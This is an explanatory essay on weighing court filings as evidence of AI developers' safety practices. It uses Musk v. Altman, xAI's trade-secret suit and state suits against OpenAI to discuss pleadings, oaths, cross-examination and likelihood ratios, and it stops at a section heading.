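# How much complaints, sworn declarations, depositions and amicus briefs count as evidence about AI companies' safety conduct

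## How a lawsuit produces statements about an AI company

Court files are one of the few places where outsiders can read how an AI developer treats safety internally. A developer's safety conduct is what it does about the risks of its models: how it tests, reviews and secures the models, whom it assigns to the work, and whether it keeps its published promises. Those promises are easy to find, but the evidence of whether a company kept them is mostly in emails, meeting notes, test results and the memories of staff, which companies seldom disclose voluntarily.

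OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board (DSB) is an internal body that reviews the company's models before release. Outsiders can learn that the board exists, but normally only insiders know whether a particular model went before it, who decided that, and what the company's directors heard about the decision. In a lawsuit, each side can demand the other's documents and question its people under oath, and some of what comes out reaches the public.

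A single lawsuit can produce accusations by a rival, sworn statements by an executive, an old email and a brief from former employees, and a news story may call any of them "court documents". *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's federal suit against OpenAI, its leaders and Microsoft, includes all of these. The press often calls it *Musk v. OpenAI*. Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and later started a competitor, xAI. He sued over OpenAI's turn from a nonprofit toward a profit-making business, so safety was one part of a larger dispute.

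### From complaint to judgment

A civil case is a non-criminal legal dispute over rights, duties or money. The plaintiff sues and the defendant responds. The plaintiff normally carries the burden of proof, which in most civil cases means that the plaintiff loses unless the evidence shows that the claim is more likely true than not. The defendant generally carries the burden for some defences, including that the plaintiff sued too late.

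A lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff's lawyers set out what they say happened and what they want the court to do. Its factual statements are allegations. A lawyer signs the complaint, but usually nobody swears to it (unless it is a "verified" complaint, which the plaintiff swears to), and no judge checks the facts before it becomes public. The defendant's lawyers reply with an answer, in which they admit or deny each allegation or say that the defendant doesn't know whether it is true. In federal court, an allegation that the defendant doesn't deny generally counts as admitted, so defendants deny a great deal. Defendants can also make allegations of their own, called counterclaims, as OpenAI did against Musk in April 2025.

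Often the defendant first files a motion to dismiss, arguing that the plaintiff would not be entitled to anything even if the complaint were true. The judge assumes for the moment that the factual allegations are true and decides whether they amount to a plausible legal claim, so neither side has to prove anything yet. In a separate suit, xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets, and Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, dismissed the case in June 2026. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI had already revised its complaint once and still "failed to plausibly allege" that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information. A caption in The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) says xAI "failed to prove" its case, which is less precise than the ruling, since the judge was assessing the complaint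 and not evidence.

If the complaint survives, the parties move to discovery, the stage in which each side must hand over documents the other requests and answer its written questions under oath. The most searching tool is the deposition, in which lawyers for all parties can question a witness under oath before trial, and every word is recorded. People outside the case can also receive a subpoena, a legal order to testify or produce documents. Anyone who receives a request or subpoena can object, and a judge then decides. For example, Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al* lists an August 2025 ruling that temporarily blocked OpenAI from seeking more information about Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy the company, and a September ruling that OpenAI had to give Musk key planning documents about its restructuring.

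Lawyers exchange discovery material privately, often under a confidentiality order. The public usually sees it only when someone attaches it to a court filing or uses it at trial, and even then the parties can ask the judge to seal it. Disclosure in one case can lead to demands in another. After excerpts from the personal journal of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, emerged in Musk's suit, authors and newspapers suing OpenAI over copyright in New York demanded the journal too. Law360 reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was resisting.

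Judges decide many questions before any witness testifies, and for those they rely on declarations. A declaration is a written statement of fact signed under penalty of perjury; an affidavit is the same thing sworn before an official. The lawyers often draft it, the witness signs it, and the other side can file a competing one or seek to question the witness later. When Musk asked the court early in the case to restrain OpenAI, its chief executive, Sam Altman, answered with a declaration. In it he denied telling OpenAI's investors that they could not also invest in xAI, according to a February 2025 summary in Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al* (2024).

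Someone who is not a party to a lawsuit can seek to file an amicus, or "friend of the court," brief. The brief is unsworn argument. Twelve former OpenAI employees sought to file one in Musk's case in April 2025.

After discovery, either side may ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on the ground that no real dispute remains over the facts that matter. Both sides now attach evidence such as declarations, deposition excerpts and internal emails. The judge reads it in the light most favourable to the party resisting the motion and does not choose between believable witnesses. So a judge who denies summary judgment has found only that a jury could reasonably side with the resisting party.

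The judge then rules, before trial, on what the jury may see and hear. A lawyer who expects the other side to raise something unfairly damaging can file a motion in limine, a request to exclude evidence before anyone offers it. In *Musk v. Altman*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out her rules in *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026). Lawyers could not show a witness any document until it had an exhibit number, which made it a marked exhibit but not yet evidence. Unless she gave express permission, jurors could not see the document until she accepted it as evidence, which made it an admitted exhibit, or the parties agreed that it was admissible. Lawyers had to make the admitted exhibits public by 3 p.m. each trial day, which is why so many of OpenAI's old emails became available within hours of a witness discussing them.

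At trial, witnesses testify under oath before the judge and any jury. The side that called the witness asks questions first, and then the other side cross-examines. In Musk's suit against OpenAI, Judge Gonzalez Rogers barred witnesses from the courtroom until they had finished testifying, a common precaution against one witness fitting an account to another's. She let jurors submit written questions. She gave Musk and the OpenAI defendants 24 hours each, including openings and closings, and gave Microsoft eight. Lawyers could also use deposition transcripts if they had lodged them with the court beforehand. Lawyers typically use transcripts to confront a witness with an earlier answer or to present testimony from someone who will not appear.

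Lawyers' choices shape the record here as much as the judge's rulings do. On 30 April 2026, Musk's team failed to object to a document during his cross-examination, which allowed wide-ranging evidence about his bid for OpenAI, as Atkins reported in *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (2026).

A jury normally decides the disputed facts in its verdict, and the court then enters judgment, its formal decision on the claims. In some cases the judge decides the facts and may use an advisory jury, whose findings are not binding. The losing side can appeal to a higher court, which mainly checks for legal errors by the trial court and does not hear the witnesses again. State courts follow much the same steps but use different names for some of them. Most civil suits end before trial because the parties settle or a judge dismisses the case, and the public may then have little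 more than the complaint and the filings on one or two motions.

| Document | Author | Sworn? | Open to cross-examination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The plaintiff's lawyers | Usually not | No |
| Amicus brief | Lawyers for an outside person or group | No | No |
| Declaration | A witness, often with a lawyer drafting | Yes, under penalty of perjury | Not when filed; only if the witness later gives a deposition or testifies |
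| Deposition or trial testimony | A witness, answering lawyers' questions | Yes | Yes |
| Exhibit, such as an email or internal report | Whoever wrote it at the time | Usually not | Only if its author testifies |

### *Musk v. Altman* in dates

Musk's case took about 21 months to go from the federal complaint to a verdict.

- 5 August 2024: Musk files the federal suit in the Northern District of California. He had brought an earlier one in state court that February.
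- November 2024 to spring 2025: Musk asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit while the case went on. The judge refuses. His lawyer, Marc Toberoff, told the press "We intend to accept the Court's offer" and looked ahead to a jury, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. The judge then set an expedited schedule and put the antitrust claims on hold, as described in Law360's *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft*. The first target was March 2026.
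- May 2025: Gonzalez Rogers trims the complaint but lets the fraud and unjust enrichment claims proceed.
- Autumn 2025: the parties fight over depositions. Process servers and investigators tried 11 times to hand a subpoena to a former interim chief executive of OpenAI before a magistrate judge (who handles pretrial disputes) let Musk send it by Federal Express. Another magistrate ruling required an OpenAI co-founder to sit for a second deposition. He contested it, and in November the judge told him to "exercise more restraint", Law360 reported.
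- 15 January 2026: the judge denies most of the defendants' requests for summary judgment. She cited a private note from 2017 in which Brockman wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). She did reject one claim outright, that Microsoft had unjustly enriched itself at Musk's expense.
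- 25 February 2026: the parties file competing briefs on what the jury should see. AI safety and the OpenAI board's firing of Altman in 2023 are among the contested subjects.
- 16 March 2026: the judge issues her first pretrial order, confirming a trial in late April and stating that she will not split it.
- April 2026: she changes her mind. She divides the trial into a phase on liability and a possible later one on remedies, and limits the jury to an advisory role, as Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* explains.
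- 27 April to 14 May 2026: jury selection takes place on the first day, and testimony begins on the second. Musk, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all testify, as do two former OpenAI directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counted hundreds of pieces of evidence. Midway through, the judge remarked that the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe", a line quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). Closing arguments, covered in Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026), came on the last day.
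- 18 May 2026: the nine jurors find that Musk sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers adopts the finding as the court's own and dismisses the claims the same day, as AP reported in *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

Musk immediately announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder (2026). The appeal starts only when the losing side files a notice. The timing may also depend on the antitrust claims that the judge had set aside, because a party in federal court usually has to wait for a ruling on every claim before appealing, unless the judge certifies part of the case as final. On the day of the verdict, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) described both sides turning to a possible second phase on those claims.

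If the appeal goes ahead, the advisory jury could matter. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026) that such verdicts technically have "no standing" with the higher court, which would review the judge's decision. MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) covers a separate appeal, which xAI took to the Ninth Circuit in July, in the suit that Judge Lin dismissed.

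### Three other cases

California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company's safeguards were inadequate. *California v. OpenAI* is only weeks old, so the complaint is still the main document in the case.

The plaintiff in *Florida v. OpenAI*, which dates from June 2026, is a state, whereas Musk, who also sued OpenAI, is a former donor and a competitor. The state's lawyers, like Musk's, have to prove what they allege.

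In the third case, the AI developer is the plaintiff. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sued the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) in 2026 after the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic supported its case with sworn declarations from its own staff.

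## What makes one statement in a court file weigh more than another

Suppose a former employee of an AI company writes that the company released a model without its usual safety review. A reader who concludes from this statement that the company did so could be wrong for several reasons. Legal scholars identified these reasons while debating hearsay, which is a statement that someone makes outside the hearing and that a party offers to prove that what it says is true. American courts generally exclude hearsay, with many exceptions.

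### Four ways testimony can mislead

The evidence scholar Edmund Morgan (1938), in *Some Suggestions for Defining and Classifying Hearsay*, described a witness as uttering "a series of sounds" from which the listener has to infer the rest. Tribe (1974), in *Triangulating Hearsay*, drew this inference as a triangle whose corners are the statement, the speaker's belief and the fact. The listener first infers the belief from the statement, which can go wrong if the speaker is ambiguous or insincere. The listener then infers the fact from the belief, which can go wrong if the speaker misperceived or misremembered what happened.

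- Ambiguous wording: "Legal signed off" may mean that a lawyer approved a release, or only that no lawyer objected.
- Insincerity: the speaker doesn't believe the statement.
- Faulty memory: a director who describes a board meeting years later may mix what she heard in the room with what she has read since.
- Faulty perception: an engineer who saw no review on the team's calendar may wrongly conclude that nobody held one.

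In Tribe's example, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission told reporters before a 1971 US nuclear test at Amchitka, Alaska, that he would take his wife and daughters to the site. The trip is an act rather than a statement, but its value as evidence that the blast was reasonably safe still depends on what the chairman believed and whether he was right. He was apparently trying to calm fears, so the trip may not have reflected his real opinion. If it did, he may still have forgotten or misread some of the data. The same doubts apply when an AI executive lets his own children use a new model.

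Some statements are themselves the act to be proved. If the question is whether a manager ordered a release without review, a genuine email containing the order answers it, because sending the email was giving the order. If a colleague's email reports the order, its weight depends on whether the colleague was honest and perceived, remembered and described the order accurately.

*The Components of Credibility*, a draft memorandum by the Advisory Committee on Evidence for the federal evidence rules, lists perception, memory and narration (the witness's choice of words) as the factors in a witness's credibility. The commentary in *Article VIII Hearsay* mentions sincerity as a possible fourth factor but treats it as an aspect of those three. Tribe's longer list, which counts sincerity separately, seems better for lawsuits about AI companies. Most of the people who testify have something at stake,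 so it helps to ask about lying separately from honest error.

Honest witnesses can get a lot wrong. Epstein (2007), in *The Great Engine That Couldn't*, retells an early experiment in which two costumed intruders burst into a convention of jurists, psychologists and physicians, scuffled, and ran out after a shot. The president asked everyone to write down what they had seen, since the matter would probably go to court. Six of the forty reports contained no false statements. Only four people correctly reported that one intruder was bareheaded, and others gave him a derby or a high hat.

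These problems are greater when the witness lacks personal knowledge, meaning she did not see, hear or do the thing herself. The evidence treatise section *§ 31.02 Rationale for Hearsay Rule* uses a shooting to explain why. If a witness testifies that another man told her he saw the accused fire, the absent man's credibility is what matters, and nobody can question him. Similarly, if a director truthfully swears that an executive told her a model had skipped review, her testimony is good evidence that the conversation took place, but its value as evidence that the model skipped review depends on the executive's credibility.

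### Admissibility, weight and proof

Admissibility is whether a court may consider an item at all, and weight is how much the item should change one's belief. Temple Law's *Hearsay* criticizes trial lawyers for fighting hard over whether hearsay is admitted and then neglecting how much weight it deserves. It suggests using Tribe's triangle to assess weight, as four grounds for attacking a statement that the judge has already admitted. An outside reader can use the same four grounds to weigh a statement in a court file.

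Whether a statement is admissible doesn't determine how much weight it deserves. A judge may exclude an informative statement because it was part of a confidential exchange with a lawyer, would inflame the jury, or came from someone who isn't there to answer questions. A judge may also admit weak evidence. In federal court, what employees write about their work can generally be used as evidence against their employer, even when the writer had no first-hand knowledge, so an admitted exhibit can contain office rumour.

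The standard of proof, "more likely than not" in most civil cases, applies to all the evidence together, not to each item. One email can have great weight and still not be enough to prove a claim, while many weak items may prove it together. A court has to decide for one side, but a reader can conclude that a claim is 40 percent likely to be true, which may be enough for some purposes, such as pressing a company for an explanation.

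### Putting numbers on weight

The likelihood ratio expresses weight as a number. It is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. To use it, one states the starting belief as odds and multiplies:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The numbers that follow are invented to show the method. A reader starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that a company released a model without a required review, which is odds of 1 to 4.

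| Imagined evidence | Chance of seeing it if the company skipped the review | Chance of seeing it if the company did not | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bare allegation in a rival's complaint | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | about 27% |
| A former employee's detailed sworn account | 60% | 15% | 4 | 50% |
| An internal email from that week recording the decision | 50% | 5% | 10 | about 71% |
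| The company's general denial | 90% | 99% | 0.9 | about 19% |

How much a statement counts depends mostly on the second column of percentages, which readers tend to forget. A rival is very likely to make the allegation if the company skipped the review, but it might well make it anyway, so the allegation raises the reader's estimate only from 20 to 27 percent. The denial is also weak evidence, because a company would probably issue one whether or not it had skipped the review.

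Nobody can measure these probabilities for a real email or witness, and two reasonable people will choose different ones. Choosing them is still useful because the two people then have to say where they differ. For example, they may disagree about how likely the former employee was to invent the story out of bitterness.

### Witnesses who share a source

The reader can multiply the ratios for several pieces of evidence together only if the pieces are independent. Three independent witnesses with a ratio of 4 each give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which turns starting odds of 1 to 4 into 16 to 1, or about 94 percent. If all three only repeat what one colleague told them, they count as one witness, so the ratio is 4 and the probability is 50 percent. Intermediate cases are common. Suppose two employees heard the story from the same colleague, but one of them also noticed that the review meeting had vanished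 from the calendar. That employee's account might multiply the ratio of 4 by 1.5, giving a ratio of 6 and a probability of 60 percent.

Witnesses can also influence each other's accounts without anyone intending it. Valentine and Maras (2011), in *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, showed 22 students a video of a staged theft. Some watched alone, while others watched in pairs and discussed it afterwards, not knowing that each had seen a slightly different version. The paired students' accounts converged, and they recalled the theft less accurately than those who had watched alone. Former colleagues at an AI company have usually had much longer to talk, and have read the same press coverage. Keeping witnesses out of the courtroom until they testify, as Judge Gonzalez Rogers did in *Musk v. Altman*, can't undo that earlier influence.

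Many witnesses can agree and still be wrong if their mistakes aren't independent. Epstein cites a case from a 1932 book by the law professor Edwin Borchard, in which seventeen witnesses identified the same innocent man as the passer of bad cheques. The real culprit did not resemble him and differed in height by several inches. If each identification had a likelihood ratio of 4 and all seventeen were independent, together they would multiply the odds of guilt by about 17 billion. Whatever caused the witnesses' mistakes, they can't have been independent. In an AI case, a complaint, an amicus brief and a dozen news stories may likewise all rely on one leaked memo.

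### What an oath adds

An oath mainly discourages deliberate lying. It may also make a witness more careful, but it can't restore a memory. In court, it combines a promise with a threat, since a deliberate lie under oath can be a crime. Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior* points out that this combination makes it hard to tell what the promise does by itself. Researchers have tried to isolate the promise's effect by having people swear or sign in experiments where lying pays and carries little or no penalty. Their results range from a very large effect to none.

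The largest comes from *Promise-Keeping and the Internal Judge* (Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval, 2026), which reports on six versions of a game played in Lyon by 757 participants. An adviser looked at three cards, each either starred or blank, and told an investor how many had stars. The computer then drew one card, and the investor made money if it had a star. The adviser earned more whenever the investor invested, and so had a reason to exaggerate. Without an oath, 9.2 percent of advisers told the truth every time. When advisers had to type out an oath of honesty and investors knew about it, 74.0 percent did. When advisers typed the oath but investors didn't know about it, 39.7 percent did.

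In the experiment closest to a courtroom, *Does the oath enhance truth-telling in eyewitness testimony?* (Jacquemet, Launay and colleagues, 2026), participants watched a video and then answered questions about it, and they could be paid more for lying. An oath reduced deception by 39.2 percent (95 percent confidence interval 20.1 to 59.5). *Truth Telling Under Oath* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2019) found that an oath halved falsehoods when the experiment explicitly labelled them as lies, but had a smaller effect when the language was neutral.

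Studies with larger samples find more modest effects from honesty oaths. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States who were playing an online tax game. Ten oaths improved compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The other eleven had no significant effect, and the experts who helped choose the oaths could not predict which would work best. The pooled studies in *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* show a small effect of 0.13 standard deviations.

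Cagala, Glogowsky and colleagues (2024), in *Commitment requests do not affect truth-telling in laboratory and online experiments*, found that signing a commitment had no effect on cheating. Almost 700 people reported a random draw and could earn money by misreporting it. Some had first signed a form acknowledging ethical principles, and others a form warning that rule-breakers could lose their place in future experiments. About 32 percent cheated, regardless of which form they had signed or whether they had signed one. The paper also describes an influential 2012 study that reported people are more honest if they sign at the top of a form than at the bottom. Other researchers could not replicate it and then raised doubts about its data, and the journal retracted it.

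A declaration in a lawsuit is uncomfortably similar to Cagala's form, since both are a stock sentence with a signature under it. But lying in a declaration can bring a much heavier penalty than missing the next experiment. The temptation to lie is also stronger, because a founder defending a company has more at stake than a student playing for five euros. None of these experiments reproduces that penalty or that temptation.

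They can at least suggest how much the promise alone might matter. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90 percent of executives would make some reassuring statement if it were true, and 40 percent would make it unsworn if it were false, a ratio of 2.25. If an oath had the pooled effect, the 40 percent would fall to about 35 and the ratio would rise to 2.6. With the mock-eyewitness effect, the figures would be about 24 percent and 3.7. A reader who initially thought the statement 20 percent likely to be true would move to 36 percent if it were unsworn, and to 39 or 48 percent if it were sworn. The oath makes the statement stronger evidence, but even with the larger effect the statement remains doubtful.

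Kingsuwankul and colleagues also distinguished detectable lies from deniable ones. An adviser who announced three stars when there were fewer would be exposed if the computer drew a blank card. Other lies, such as announcing two stars when there was one, were deniable because a blank could be bad luck. Among advisers who lied at least once, the public oath cut detectable lies from 27.8 to 15.0 percent of opportunities. Deniable lies fell only from 63.2 to 53.2 percent, a difference that may be due to chance. So an oath should add more weight to a specific statement, which a single document could contradict, than to a vague one. The investors seem to have sensed this, since knowing about the oath mainly made them more willing, at first, to believe an announcement of three stars.

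### What cross-examination adds

John Henry Wigmore, who wrote the best-known American treatise on evidence, called cross-examination the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". The Supreme Court quoted him in 1970, and Epstein found the phrase 411 times when searching a database of court decisions in 2006. In *False Accuracy in Criminal Trials*, Griffin (2024) finds that constitutional precedent, evidence theory and trial procedure all treat cross-examination as a kind of lie detector. She argues that courts overlook its limits and drawbacks.

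The experiments mostly support her. In Valentine and Maras's study, a trainee barrister cross-examined the students about four weeks after they had watched the theft. They changed many of their answers, including correct ones. Nearly three quarters conceded at least one of the four points the barrister was seeking, and accuracy fell by about a quarter. Those who had watched alone lost their advantage. The figures are rough because there were only 22 witnesses.

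In an experiment reported in *The Diagnostic Value of Children's Responses to Cross-Examination Questioning* (Zajac, Irvine and colleagues, 2016), 65 children aged 6 to 11 played computer games with a parent, and half of the parents coached their child to lie. Under cross-examination, the coached children became more accurate, but the truthful children became less accurate. Because both groups moved away from their first story, a listener can't tell from a changed answer alone whether the witness was lying at first.

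Good cross-examination doesn't reliably help jurors evaluate evidence. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* describes a trial simulation in which a well-informed lawyer cross-examined an expert on the scientific quality of an intelligence test. The questioning did not help 192 mock jurors evaluate the evidence. Disputes about how well a company tested a model for dangerous abilities seem at least as hard for jurors to follow.

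It is uncertain how far this carries over to *Musk v. Altman*. The students and children were recalling a video or a game and had no documents to check their memories against. A chief executive has lawyers to prepare him, and his questioner has his old emails. Cross-examination may well work better there, at least against ambiguity. The questioner can ask which review the witness means, when it took place and who told him about it, and each answer narrows what he can later claim to have meant. In the terms of the Lyon experiment, these questions can turn a deniable lie into a detectable one. They can also show within a minute or so that a witness lacks personal knowledge. They help much less when a memory has faded, and "I don't recall" is hard to disprove.

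So Wigmore's praise is too strong as a general claim about truth. A reader learns more from the specific answers, and from the documents the questioner shows the witness, than from the fact that the witness was questioned.

### Old documents, interests and selection

An email from the week of a release has two advantages over later testimony about it. The writer's memory was fresh, and the writer usually wasn't expecting a lawsuit. But emails can still mislead, because people at work write in shorthand, pass on gossip, and sometimes write to create a record. In Brockman's 2017 note about the nonprofit, for example, the words "cannot say that we are committed", read alone, could mean that he had decided to leave the nonprofit structure or that he didn't want to promise something still undecided.

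A speaker's interests affect the second probability in the ratio, which is how likely the speaker would be to make the statement if it were false. A competitor such as Musk would be fairly likely to make accusations whether or not they were true. An executive who admits a lapse by his own team is more persuasive, because he had strong reasons to keep quiet. Former employees' interests are harder to judge, because some hold shares that would lose value if their criticism hurt the company, and others now work for a rival. It helps to find out which applies before deciding how much weight to give their statements.

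Lawyers choose which of the other side's documents to show, and in a large archive they can nearly always find something bad. Suppose they can read 100,000 emails, and that even at a careful company one email in 50,000 looks damning. They will find two such emails on average, and the chance of finding at least one is about 86 percent. At a careless company, where such emails are ten times as common, the chance is practically 100 percent. Finding one damning email is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely at a careless company as at a careful one, which would raise a reader's estimate that the company is generally careless from 20 to 22 percent. The number of damning emails would be much more informative (about two at a careful company and twenty at a careless one), but the lawyers have no reason to reveal how many harmless emails they passed over. The other side can correct distorted quotations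 by supplying the missing context, and it can add documents that favour its own case, but the two selections together still aren't a fair sample.

### Ranking documents by type

One shortcut is to rank documents by type, with cross-examined testimony at the top, then declarations, then complaints and briefs. The argument for this is that each type has fixed safeguards, such as an oath or hostile questions, that these safeguards make false statements rarer, and that reliability varies more between types than within them. If so, readers can judge a statement by the document it appears in.

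The first premise is close to true, and the second is plausible for oaths but less secure for cross-examination. The third is false. For example, an unsworn complaint might quote an internal email, with its date, sender and recipients: "We're shipping Thursday without the safety review." In response, a vice-president might state in a sworn declaration that the company "takes safety extremely seriously and follows appropriate processes". The defendant has the original email and would soon expose a misquotation. If the quotation is accurate, it might deserve the ratio of 10 from the table. The vice-president could honestly sign her statement whether or not that model had a review, since she may consider skipping it appropriate, so its ratio is close to 1 even though it is sworn.

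A defender of the ranking can fairly reply that the email is a document from the time, quoted in the complaint, and that such documents belong near the top. But the reader then has to check where each sentence in a filing came from, which the ranking was supposed to make unnecessary. Document type is still a sensible first guess when the reader knows nothing else, as when a headline mentions only "a sworn statement", but it should give way to what the reader learns from examining the sentence itself.

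### Events, motives and cultures

An item's weight also depends on what it is meant to prove. One good record, or one witness who was there, can settle whether a specific event happened, such as whether GPT-4 Turbo went before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board. General impressions of the company, even from ten people, add little to the answer.

A claim about motive, for instance that executives skipped a review to beat a competitor, needs evidence of what they were thinking. Private notes and messages from the time are the best source, preferably several that agree, because a single line can easily be ambiguous. An executive's testimony years later about his own reasons is weaker evidence, because although he knows them better than anyone, he also has the most to gain from describing them favorably. The evidence also has to fit the claim better than it fits other explanations. A message about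 a competitor's launch date is consistent with a rushed release, but also with a company that watched the competition and reviewed its model properly.

"OpenAI neglects safety" is a claim about a company's culture, which covers hundreds of decisions by many people over years. One skipped or thorough review can't establish whether it is true. Useful evidence would cover a fair sample of those decisions, showing how many releases went through review, how often managers overrode the reviewers, and how much time and staff the work received. Consistent accounts from people in different teams who had not compared notes would also help. Lawsuits seldom produce such evidence, because lawyers look for the most striking examples and a court usually has to decide only whether particular people broke particular duties.

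## Complaints: what a plaintiff alleges

A pleaded allegation is a statement of fact that a party makes in a pleading (a complaint, an answer or a counterclaim) and must prove if the other side disputes it. From the allegations in a complaint, the defendant learns what to answer and the judge learns what the case is about. Allegations aren't evidence, so a plaintiff who brings nothing else to trial loses.

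Complaints contain both factual allegations and legal conclusions, such as "OpenAI is a public nuisance", which put a legal label on the facts. Lawyers often combine the two in one sentence, so a reader has to separate them before judging how much any of it counts as evidence.

### What the rules require

Rule 8 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires "a short and plain statement of the claim". The plaintiff doesn't have to attach evidence, and may even plead alternative versions of events that contradict each other.

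The Supreme Court raised the standard for complaints in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). Telephone customers had accused regional phone companies of agreeing not to compete, mainly because each had stayed out of the others' territory. The Court answered that each company might have stayed out for its own reasons, and that a complaint needs enough facts to make the claim "plausible on its face". In *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), a Pakistani man detained after the September 11 attacks alleged that the attorney general and the FBI director had approved harsh detention because of religion and national origin. The Court said that a judge should first set aside legal conclusions and bare assertions, then assume that the remaining allegations are true and ask whether they support a reasonable inference that the defendant is liable. A plausible claim has to be more than possible, but it doesn't have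 to be probable.

A judge would set aside a complaint's statement that "the company recklessly ignored safety", but would assume the truth of "on 3 March the head of research cancelled the next day's safety review". An outside reader should also prefer the second statement, because a calendar could disprove it.

Rule 9(b) is stricter about fraud. The plaintiff has to say who made the false statement, when, where, and what was false about it, but may allege knowledge and intent "generally". So a complaint that accuses an executive of lying about safety has to identify the statement exactly. It can give much less detail for the claim that he knew the statement was false, which is usually the worst part of the accusation.

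Many allegations are made "on information and belief", which means the plaintiff has no first-hand knowledge but has some information that leads it to believe the allegation. Readers can't tell from the phrase whether that information is a leaked memo or little more than a hunch. Courts are fairly tolerant of such allegations when the defendant holds the facts, as an AI company does with its own test results.

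The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which began the state's suit against OpenAI, opens with this wording, so it applies to everything that follows, even the state's own dealings with the company. The office's complaint in *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al*, a case about computer code for 3D-printed guns, opens in nearly the same words. This seems to be the office's standard opening, so it probably isn't a sign of unusual doubt about OpenAI.

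### Why a judge assumes the allegations are true

On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes the allegations are true because the defendant still has most of the documents and disputed facts are decided at trial. A ruling that the case may proceed isn't a finding of fact, so it shouldn't change a reader's estimate of what happened.

A dismissal isn't a finding of fact either, though a reader can learn a little from one. If a plaintiff gets a second attempt and still can't supply specifics, as happened with xAI in its trade-secret suit, it probably doesn't have them.

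California and Florida sued OpenAI in their own state courts, where the federal rules don't apply. A California complaint must state "the facts constituting the cause of action", meaning the legally relevant facts but not the evidence for them. A defendant who thinks those facts don't amount to a legal claim can file a demurrer, California's version of the motion to dismiss. As in federal court, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and disregards legal conclusions, but California courts have not adopted the *Twombly* test, so the judge doesn't consider whether the allegations are plausible. If California's complaint survives a demurrer, that will be even weaker evidence of its truth than a federal ruling denying a motion to dismiss.

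### What restrains a plaintiff

A lawyer who signs a federal complaint certifies under Rule 11 that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that the factual claims have evidentiary support. She can include claims that don't yet have support if she labels them as likely to have it after discovery. Judges can penalise a lawyer who breaks the rule, but they do so sparingly, and an opponent who wants a penalty must first give her 21 days to withdraw the claim. California has a similar rule with the same grace period.

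Plaintiffs have little reason to fear the defamation suits that make newspapers careful. Under California's litigation privilege, nobody can sue a party for defamation over statements made in a court case and connected to it, even if the party knew they were false. A separate protection covers journalists who report the allegations fairly. A defendant who wins can sue for malicious prosecution, but has to prove that the plaintiff had no reasonable grounds and acted from malice. California's public employees are immune from that claim too, so the state's lawyers had less to fear from such a suit than Musk did.

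An attorney general's office has more reputation to lose than most plaintiffs, because it appears before the same judges year after year. The strongest restraint on false allegations is probably the risk of being exposed. That risk works well for quotations, dates and numbers, but badly for claims about a company's "culture", which no single document can refute.

Complaints in securities cases can rely on witnesses whom nobody has yet questioned under oath. Since 1995, federal law has required shareholders who sue for fraud to plead detailed facts before they can get any documents. Their lawyers therefore hire investigators to interview former employees, who appear in the complaint under labels such as "Confidential Witness 1". In a case against Boeing over its 787 aircraft, shareholders relied on an unnamed source who had supposedly seen the results of failed wing tests. The judge let the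 case continue largely because of his account. When Boeing's lawyers questioned him under oath, he denied nearly everything the complaint attributed to him, including that he had worked for Boeing. The shareholders' lawyers had never spoken to him. The judge dismissed the case, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2013, and the lawyers later had to pay a penalty.

A witness who disowns a statement in a complaint may still have made it. Judge Jed Rakoff heard several confidential witnesses in person in a shareholder case against Lockheed Martin after some had disowned what the complaint attributed to them. He concluded in 2013 that the investigator had led some of them to present guesses as facts, and that some had later felt pressure to deny things they had said. A former AI researcher who still wants to work in the industry might feel the same pressure. These cases can't show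 how often alleged facts turn out to be unsupported, because courts check the basis for a complaint's allegations only when a defendant gives them a reason. But they are good grounds for giving an unnamed insider's account less weight until someone has questioned him.

### California's complaint against OpenAI

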